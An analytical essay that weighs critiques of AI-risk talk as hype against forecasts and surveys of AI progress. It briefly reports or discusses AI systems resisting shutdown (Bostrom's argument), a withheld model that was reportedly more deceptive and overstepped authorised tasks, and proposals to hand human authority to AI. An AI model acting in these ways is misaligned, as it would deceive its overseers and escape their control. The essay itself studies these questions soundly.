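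Grba is less reliable on the arguments themselves. He presents Bostrom as assuming that any intelligent machine will want to dominate, and sees no reason why software would choose that purpose. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on that assumption. A machine with almost any goal would have some reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it reach the goal. Someone can dispute that reasoning, but Bostrom's past as an Extropian is not evidence against it.

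Grba also argues that nobody can forecast AGI reliably without a precise definition of intelligence, and that an unprecedented event has no past cases to compare it with. These arguments are reasons for everyone to be less confident, including people who are sure that AGI will not arrive, but they cannot justify his conclusion that speculation about AI is "utterly frivolous".

### Becker's history and Becker's physics

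In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, connects plans for superintelligence and space colonies with old science fiction and with the billionaires who pay for such thinking. He writes of Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists". He also argues on physical grounds that some of the plans would not work, an objection that does not depend on where the plans came from.

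For example, he imagines an asteroid as large as the one that struck 66 million years ago. He would rather stay on Earth than move to a base on Mars like the one Musk wants to build. He concedes that everyone on Earth would probably die, but argues that the people on Mars would certainly die once the supply ships stopped.

Ćirković, an astronomer, replies that Becker treats an early plan as if it could never change. He imagines a Sumerian engineer of 3100 BC who knows only stone wheels and concludes that lands without the right stone will always have to import wheels. Ćirković argues that every colony depends on outside supplies at first, and that starting sooner will end this dependence sooner.

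Becker is right about the base he describes, and Ćirković is right that it is weak evidence about every possible settlement. But starting sooner means finishing sooner only if settlements always take equally long to become self-sufficient. Suppose settlers who left in 2030 would need 200 years, and those who left in 2080 with better equipment would need 100. The later group would be self-sufficient 50 years earlier. The wheel is also a convenient example because we already know it succeeded.

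Ćirković's most serious charge is that Becker contradicts himself. Ćirković says that if superintelligence is an impossible fantasy, nobody needs heavy regulation to stop companies from building it, and if people will never leave Earth, space settlement cannot threaten to drain resources from better causes. The second argument is wrong, because a project that is certain to fail can still take resources from better causes. The first depends on what the regulation is for. A law against creating superintelligence would be pointless if nobody could create it, but a law limiting what companies do to workers or the climate while they try would not be. Ćirković paraphrases Becker's two statements about AI without quoting them, so his readers cannot tell which kind of law Becker had in mind.

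They also disagree about what technology is. Becker writes that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and that "Technology can't heal the world." Ćirković replies by citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world", and argues that many social solutions are technology as well. Becker could accept this wider definition and keep his point. If people go hungry beside full warehouses, it isn't obvious that they need a more intelligent machine, even if we call the food distribution system a technology.

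Ćirković dislikes Becker's attention to motives but spends a lot of time on Becker's own. He attributes the book to radical socialism, accuses Becker of stirring up jealousy of Silicon Valley's successes, and notes that a billionaire's foundation gave Becker a grant, but these points don't help settle whether a colony on Mars could survive without supply ships.

### What a family tree can show

The history of an idea is good evidence about the motives of people who adopt it when documents support each step. In 2010 "general intelligence" was close to a taboo subject among researchers and nobody was selling AGI, so profit alone does not explain very well why DeepMind's founders chose it as their goal. Their contacts with singularitarians explain it better. The history matters less for Google and Microsoft, which Torres concedes are also motivated by profit.

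Tracing the history of an idea can also suggest where to look for blind spots. If a movement inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, we might expect it to still do so. Globaia reports an example from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that gave people points only for an IQ above 120 and assigned low value to those who worked on poverty or climate change. The history only made such a system likely enough to be worth looking for. The evidence for it is Cremer's report, which would be just as troubling if the movement had no knowledge of Galton.

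Rejecting the possibility of building the machine because of where the idea came from would be the genetic fallacy. Gebru notes that Hinton and Bengio, who developed much of the technology behind current AI, came from outside the bundle, and Torres recalls that its members once struggled to interest the two researchers in superintelligence. The methods that made AI powerful therefore have a largely separate history from the movement that wanted AGI. A method with bad origins may also still work. Galton devised the modern statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity, and researchers who look for racial bias in software still use it.

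## Asking who gains from the claims

Many of the people who talk about superintelligence today own part of a company that is trying to build it, which gives them a more obvious motive than an inherited belief. Some critics therefore argue that such talk, hopeful or fearful, mainly serves people with something to sell. Hopeful talk is easy to explain, since sellers usually praise their products, but it is harder to see what a company gains by telling people that its product might kill them.

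### Why a warning might work as an advertisement

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna define hype as exaggerating something's importance so that people feel they must buy it or invest in it early to avoid missing out. AI hype, they think, also ties the product to a popular fantasy about machines with minds. Both the cheerful versions of this fantasy, such as the obliging computer in *Star Trek*, and the frightening ones, such as the murderous HAL 9000 in *2001*, make the seller look powerful.

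Bender and Hanna regard "AI" as a marketing term. It covers programs that make decisions about bail or loans, classify images, recommend films, translate speech and generate text. Someone impressed by a fluent chatbot may therefore trust an unrelated program to decide who gets social benefits. When the term was out of favour with funders, companies sold translation and speech software without it, then brought it back in the 2010s when funding returned. This is decent evidence that companies use the label when it helps them raise money, though a relabelled product may still work.

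Bender and Hanna's main example of fear as publicity comes from the US Senate. In late 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that distracts people from harm happening now. They would rather legislators thought about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a theft.

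Religion News Service quotes the critics as accepting that some people who sign public statements about AI risk are sincere. They say others are running the con, either to attract investment, like Musk and Altman, or to fund a research centre, like Malo Bourgon. They sum this up as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Bourgon is an odd example, because he runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, which wants to stop companies from building superintelligence.

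Sincere people can still help with the selling. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connected it with the writer Cory Doctorow's jokes about Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Zuckerberg's company, Meta, tells investors that it is amazingly good at getting people to buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating that pitch, though disapprovingly. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI, and its presenter admitted that his own publication was often fond of criti-hype.

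Vinsel's term "criti-hype" is useful, but anyone who applies it must first show that the seller's claim is inflated, because a critic who repeats a true claim is just giving a warning.

### Four steps from prophecy to policy

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, gives the fullest account of how such talk might turn into power. His December 2025 essay in *Noema* describes roughly this sequence:

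1. Company leaders present superintelligence as inevitable, so people stop asking whether anyone should build it.
2. Public attention moves from the harm AI does now to the catastrophe it might cause later.
3. Investors pay enormous sums, because ordinary measures of a business seem irrelevant to humanity's last invention.
4. Governments rely on the people who gave the warning, since only they seem able to keep everyone safe.

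The money from the third step then pays for more research, which makes the original prediction look truer.

On inevitability, O'Sullivan observes that forecasters keep putting AGI between five and twenty years away, which is close enough to justify investing at once but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. Bender makes a related complaint in *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025), an episode of her podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She says technology executives her age treat the future they grew up reading about as settled and ask only how fast to run towards it.

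This describes executives better than the people campaigning against them. Someone who wants a worldwide halt to large training runs must believe that people can stop superintelligence. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many of the forecasters he criticises want much the same.

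O'Sullivan's evidence supports the second step least. He points to President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its firmest duties on the developers of the largest models, to a British taskforce on extreme risks, and to a part of the EU's AI Act about dangers that may appear later. But he also says that the order mentions civil rights and labour, and that the Act tries to regulate present harms. A legislature can deal with both present harms and future risks. To show that attention to future risks displaced work on present harms, he would need a case in which lawmakers dropped, say, a bill on facial recognition because they had spent their time on superintelligence.

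In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book, Bender and Hanna trace the use of AI hype to raise money to the Cold War, when researchers won military funding by invoking the Soviet threat and arguing that human beings were not very complicated. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning, nearly half of what they invested that quarter.

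These figures don't show that prophecy attracted the money. A story in *The AI Con* suggests another explanation. In December 2012 Hinton and two students auctioned a company with no product and only a name on its website. Four companies bid, and Google won at $44 million. Apart from its three founders, the company's only asset was a paper showing that their method, deep learning, worked. The bidders may have had grand hopes for AI, but they were paying for people who had just produced a result.

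Promises of superintelligence can do lasting damage even if they are false. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a long-standing supporter of fusion energy, recognises the pitch that utopia is one more round of investment away. He worries that by the time a deadline passes, governments will already have taken money from clean energy and education. O'Sullivan adds that private investors will keep the profits if AI succeeds, while the public will pay much of the bill if it fails.

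O'Sullivan's best evidence about authority concerns OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Altman over doubts about his candour, the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main funder, offered to hire them. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with capital. He is convincing about who controls OpenAI. But the directors could fire Altman only because OpenAI's founders had put a non-profit board in charge, so in this case the talk of a mission at first made the chief executive easier to remove.

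### What 81 papers took for granted

Even if sellers have inflated the danger, careful academic writing about it might be sound. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined that writing in *AI going rogue?*. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. Removing duplicates and papers that barely touched on the subject left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, looking for undefended assumptions.

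| Topic | What the papers tended to do | What readers should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Compare machines with people and rely on games and benchmarks. Many assume that consciousness will emerge | Does "AI" turn into "AGI" partway through? |
| Timing | Calculate dates and probabilities | Can anyone calculate the risk of such an event? |
| Material conditions | Leave out chips, money, ownership and regulation | Who would own and supply the machines? |
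| The speaker | Most authors are computer scientists or engineers | Does the author gain from the attention? |

Bareis and colleagues are most persuasive on the third row. A system that rapidly becomes more capable still needs chips and electricity, and almost none of the papers discussed where these would come from. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that hardware was improving more slowly and that research was yielding less for the same effort. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion should be able to answer these arguments.

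They also suggest that numbers make an author look like an expert on the future and pressure readers to act. That can happen, but not all the numbers in these papers are alarming. Two authors argued that AI built around language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent.

The review has some weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues write "many", "some" and "almost no" where they could have given counts, so readers cannot tell how common each fault is. They admit that their databases leave out part of the field, and that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. They also list Thiel and Andreessen among those who moved the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, although both men attack people who want to slow AI down.

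Borrowing a phrase from the historian David Brock, they call these futures "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have in place of the real ones. This conclusion goes further than their review can support. They found faults in the arguments, such as leaving out chip factories, and someone may be able to fix those faults.

They also cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as an example of the doom story shaping policy. The bill would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If the doom story was meant to serve those companies, in this case it led to a bill they didn't want.

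### What the word "hype" leaves out

Some critics on the left think this line of attack has the wrong target. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, so calling AI hype is a claim about how well the tool works. They argue that eliminating all the false promises would solve hardly any of the problems.

Their clearest example is a US State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The software will certainly flag the wrong people. Blix and Glimmer argue that these random mistakes, which a critic of hype would call a failure, help if the government wants people to keep quiet, because everyone starts to think they could be next.

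Bender and Hanna say that claims about AI replacing workers are advertising. Blix and Glimmer agree, but point out that the advertising is aimed at employers and investors. To workers who overhear it, it is a threat, much like being told in a meeting that everyone will lose their jobs if they join a union. The threat can work even if the machine is mediocre, because companies often accept lower quality at a lower price, just as many people buy IKEA furniture that may not survive a second move.

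For example, suppose a translator charges $40 a page, but a client can get a poor machine draft for $1 and pay someone else $19 to correct it. If the client thinks this $20 version is worth $10 less than the translator's, the translator can charge no more than $30. The translator has lost a quarter of the fee even though the machine has not replaced anyone.

In this example, the threat would stop working if the draft were so bad that correcting it cost $45, because the client would soon notice. So the tool's quality still matters to workers, although it doesn't have to be nearly as good as the salesman promised. Blix and Glimmer also give no wage figures, so they explain how AI could depress pay without showing that it has.

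Their objection counts against critics who expect the harm to stop once laboratories give up their grand ambitions. Newport thinks the damage is a side effect of chasing superintelligence, and that laboratories could avoid it by acting responsibly and concentrating on useful products. But a program that helps a government find people to deport is useful to that government.

### Warnings that cost the companies something

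Critics can call it salesmanship both when Altman soothes the public and when Amodei alarms it. Because this theory explains both equally well, it doesn't predict either one. To test it, we need cases in which taking the danger seriously cost a company money, and two occurred in 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not sell them until it restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare recounted this in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The episode is a problem for O'Sullivan's claim that the role of humanity's guardian comes with minimal regulation.

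It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic was sincere, because Anthropic did not choose to withdraw the models. A critic could add that few advertisements are as effective as a government treating a product as a matter of national security. The episode evidently did not ruin the company's prospects, since it sold shares to the public five months later.

OpenAI's decision in September is better evidence because it was voluntary. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

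If OpenAI's safety work were only for show, we would expect it to stop when it delayed a product. The decision therefore counts against the simplest version of the critics' theory, but not very heavily. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company with no interest in human extinction might hold it back for its customers' sake. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

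Critics can reasonably ask why the sacrifices are so small. Anyone who thinks a project has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people is accepting 8 million deaths in expectation, and a month's delay is small by comparison. The usual answer is that a less careful rival would get there first. O'Sullivan calls this a "race to the bottom of responsibility", because every company can give the same excuse. The answer could be both true and convenient. A company that believed this answer should be eager for an agreement binding all its rivals, but ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over calls in September 2026 for a coordinated slowdown.

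### People with nothing to sell

Warnings also come from people who don't profit from AI. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic before he accused it of gambling with our lives. Hinton made a fortune from AI, but he left Google in 2023 and now warns about it in retirement. There was no AI industry to promote when Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, or when Good wrote about utopia or extermination in 1959.

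One answer from the critics is that money is not the only reward. O'Sullivan describes universities setting up centres on AI safety because they need funding, and young researchers following the money and prestige. That may well happen, but critics have careers too. Bender and Hanna sell a book and podcast merchandise. If such rewards discredited a speaker, they would discredit almost everyone.

Vinsel's idea provides the better answer, since people with nothing to gain may be repeating what the sellers told them. This could be true of a worried journalist or politician. It is less plausible for Hinton, who helped to invent the technology and does not depend on the sellers to understand it. It cannot be true of Turing or Good, who gave the warning before today's executives did. The executives got the idea from these predecessors, though they may be exploiting it.

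### The quarrel of November 2026

The critics' best recent evidence came from the executives. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, described a view that its sources called common inside Anthropic. Some employees there think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once these are clearly better at using it. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people have a good reason to drive less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

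Mills collected similar remarks by Amodei. In February he had said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide about its product vision, which came out during a lawsuit, described "a utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase resembles the "Robot God" that Carrico had been joking about since 2007.

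Rivals had already objected without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Dean Ball, who works for Altman as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it was pleased about it.

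Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X, calling the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender free will "absurd". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks it would be terrible to let AI govern, but has mixed views about letting it finish particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also said that companies may need to limit how freely AI builds the next generation of AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

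He then accused other chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

O'Sullivan had written almost exactly this a year earlier about companies describing their pursuit of profit in the language of caution, but had included Anthropic among them. Amodei knows the business from the inside, so his accusation carries some weight, but he was also a competitor with shares to protect. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows him opening trading at Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November. Six days later,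 on the day of the quarrel, the shares fell below their first-day price.

The quarrel also supports the critics because everyone in it took superintelligence for granted and argued only about what people should let it do, which is how the first of O'Sullivan's four steps is supposed to work. The participants were mostly executives, though Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, joined in that week, telling Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

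But Mills also reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions, because they thought it was feeding a public backlash. Executives who believed that such talk sold their products would welcome it. So the quarrel is good evidence that they choose their words with customers and voters in mind, but weaker evidence that grand talk about superintelligence is good for business. By November, some of them evidently thought it was bad for business.

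### A motive is not proof

A company that sells flood insurance may want to frighten people, but the river can still flood. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues similarly that debating the schemes of corporate executives cannot settle whether AI will kill us. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* agrees with Doctorow about the industry's grifters and dubious finances, but says it is a fallacy to conclude from them that the risk of catastrophe is a marketing ploy.

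By the same logic, executives who lose money by acting on a warning have not shown that it is correct.

One place critics could look for proof of deceit is private documents. Executives would have been deceitful if they told one another that superintelligence was a fairy tale while telling investors it was close. The "god in a box" slide does not help the critics here, because it suggests that people at Anthropic spoke as grandly in their own documents as in public. But a slide about product vision may also have been part of a sales pitch.

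Critics can also look at what people said before they had anything to sell. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, a year before he co-founded OpenAI, though he had already put money into DeepMind. A fair study would compare many such people's estimates before and after they joined or left a company. If the estimates rose when people acquired shares and fell when they sold them, the critics would have strong evidence of exaggeration. Coxon's view did not soften when he left, but that is only one case.

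The seller's motive matters most when outsiders cannot check the claim. Mills writes that leading companies are developing models that some of their employees consider too powerful ever to release. That could be very important news or just advertising, and the public cannot tell which. If the model were released, anyone who distrusts the company could try it for themselves.

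## The record of predictions on both sides

Outsiders can check old predictions against what happened, even though they cannot examine an unreleased model. They can check critics the same way, if the critics wrote something that events could contradict.

### Four types of prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat any statement about future AI as a prediction if it could turn out to be false. They sort predictions into four types:

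- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- Scenarios describe what would follow from some condition. For example, if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, many people will lose their jobs.
- Plans describe a method that would work, such as building an AI by scanning a brain and simulating it.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about an approach or the whole field, including claims that AI is impossible.

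Forecasters in this debate mostly offer dates, which can be checked once they pass. Critics mostly make claims about the whole field. The claim that machines will never understand anything, for example, has no deadline, and people can argue indefinitely about what counts as understanding.

Armstrong and colleagues try to correct this imbalance by extracting testable claims from philosophical arguments. For instance, they take from Searle's Chinese room the claim that researchers were fooling themselves when they gave a program's symbols labels such as "red" and "block", and that this approach would not succeed. Searle did not offer this as a forecast, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that a philosopher may disown the claims they extract.

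They also explain why anyone's predicted date for human-level AI deserves suspicion. Experts judge well when they repeat the same task and soon find out how they did, but human-level AI will arrive only once, and a forecaster may wait decades for the result. It may also require new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come, though a manager can often estimate how long hard work will take. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote.

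### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

Under the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, ten men would work for two months and make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think it would have looked like the most reliable prediction available. Its organisers included people who had designed real computers, they divided the problem into parts, and they knew that a machine could not simply search every possibility. They still badly underestimated the work. Computers already did mathematics that only very skilled people could do, so parsing English did not look much harder.

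That verdict is a little harsh, because the proposal promised an advance within a summer rather than a finished machine. But machines took decades to use language well.

Armstrong and colleagues rate Dreyfus much higher, though he was an outsider with no training in AI. They call his 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially his warning that the field kept going from early success to grand claims to disappointment. They fault him for going to extremes in concluding that digital computers had little further to go. They are too generous in crediting him with seeing that decent chess computers were still a long way off, since he lost to one in 1967.

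Choosing between these predictions by credentials would therefore have been a mistake. Trusting outsiders in general would be no better, since most of their predictions about AI also fail. Someone who always predicts that machines will fail looks prescient whenever progress stalls, so a decade of correct predictions is weak evidence of skill.

Kurzweil made many more predictions that can be checked. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues broke into 172 statements. They gave nine volunteers the statements in random order and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments, rating 27 percent "true", 15 percent "weakly true", 14 percent "weakly false" and 32 percent "false", and could not classify the other 11 percent. They judged Kurzweil at least weakly right in 42 percent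 of the assessments, or 48 percent of those that reached a verdict.

Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores of 102 out of 108 (94 percent) and 127 out of 147 (86 percent). Armstrong and colleagues find his real score impressive because many of the predictions were specific. For example, he expected people to combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the processing power of a human brain. But the inflated self-assessments suggest he does not learn much from his mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues recommend paying more attention to his model, in which computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, than to his judgement.

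They have less respect for Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which puts biological evolution and technology on one curve. They test it by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the ancient Greeks had started a small industrial revolution, or a worse plague had ruined Europe before the Renaissance, the dates on the curve would have shifted by centuries. It is much harder to think of an accident that would have stopped computers from getting cheaper in a society that kept its technology. This supports Lanier's complaint about the slide that began with the Cambrian explosion, but does not undermine Kurzweil's chart of computing.

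A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, because forecasters can raise it by choosing safer questions. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its full-hit rate of 48 percent is slightly higher than Kurzweil's 42 percent, but he was predicting ten years ahead.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

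Two researchers searched the online literature for a companion study, which Armstrong and colleagues summarise, and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. The dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so expertise made no visible difference.

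More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those still open. This is good evidence for O'Sullivan's complaint that AGI is always near enough to invest in but too far off to check.

Another result counts against the critics who compare forecasting with religion. If people predicted AI because they hoped it would save them from dying, they should tend to choose dates just before their own likely deaths. The study found no evidence that they did. Wishful thinking could still have shifted the dates in other ways, but this is one of the few times anyone has tested the idea with numbers.

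### What AI researchers expect

Predictions that people choose to publish may not represent their field, so Utilitarian, one of Carrico's commenters, proposed a survey in 2007. Several surveys now exist, including Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

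Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best series of surveys, which they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025). They asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked some of them the same question about every occupation. The latest survey they report, from October 2023, had 2,778 participants.

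| Year of survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date researchers predicted for every task hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years closer in about one, the year ChatGPT came out. The expected wait fell from about 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, whereas it would have stayed the same if researchers had just been pushing the date back as time passed. Crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus shifted even faster. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), their median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

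The exact dates are less reliable than the direction, because the answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but researchers put the two 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They also asked half the participants how likely the milestone was by certain years, and the other half in which year it would reach a certain probability. The first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years, and the second group's implied 17. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys, but the shift is still informative because both surveys used the same mix of wordings.

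Estimates of very small probabilities may be the least reliable, because they can depend on the format in which people answer. A forum post whose title begins *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes a 2023 survey that asked about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "one in so many".

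*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues looked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Their results still refute the claim that no serious scientist takes these predictions seriously. Asked whether an intelligence explosion argument like Good's was broadly correct, the median researcher chose "even chance". Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

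The newest large panel expects AGI later than Metaculus does. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as the outcomes of elections and wars. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, meaning AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought this 80 percent likely before 2100. If it happened at all, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters expected it in 2047.

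The condition matters because an 80 percent chance before 2100 leaves a 20 percent chance that it comes later or never. The experts' overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent somewhat after 2050, and their other answers suggest roughly 2057.

### How the surveys have done so far

None of these dates has arrived, but the same people also predicted smaller milestones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such predictions with what happened. The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

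The experts in the 2025 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer but disagreed with one another. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30 percent. On a hard programming test, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached that score on one set of the questions soon after the survey closed.

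Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public most underestimated how well AI would do in tests, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This conclusion suits him, since he had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also criticises himself for having given AI only a 7 percent chance of the mathematical breakthrough by December 2027. In the critics' favour, he reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

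### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast of the period, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and then builds superintelligence, all during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland. They published it on 3 April 2025 with two endings, and said they were aiming for "predictive accuracy".

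The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but thought it would more likely than not come later. Someone can hold both views by giving 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less than that, with most of the total falling after 2027. Newspapers often wrongly reported that the group was confident about 2027.

The group, now called the AI Futures Project, marked its own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). On things it could measure, events had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. Some of the results were:

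- The authors expected AI to score 85 percent on a standard programming test by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 percent.
- They expected the leading company to have annual revenue of about $18 billion. OpenAI had about $20 billion.
- They had a company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
- They imagined one company leading its rivals by three to nine months. The real lead was no more than about two.

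One of their grades depends on which prediction they count. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Progress on that measure was 66 percent as fast as their published graph predicted. But the graph contained an error, and progress was 104 percent as fast as in a typical run of their actual model. People who grade their own predictions should probably use the version that readers saw.

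By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. It also recorded a clear miss, since the scenario had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and this did not seem to have happened.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts often. In 2021, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. When AI 2027 came out, their dates were 2028 and 2031. By January 2026, after a year of slower progress than they had expected, they had moved to later dates, the end of 2030 and 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents then improved quickly, and in April both made their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier.

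The sharpest revision came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed. By that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

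This surprised even the "AI 2027" team. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that under their most aggressive model, such a large speed-up by November had less than a 4 percent chance, and they had made that forecast less than three months earlier. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

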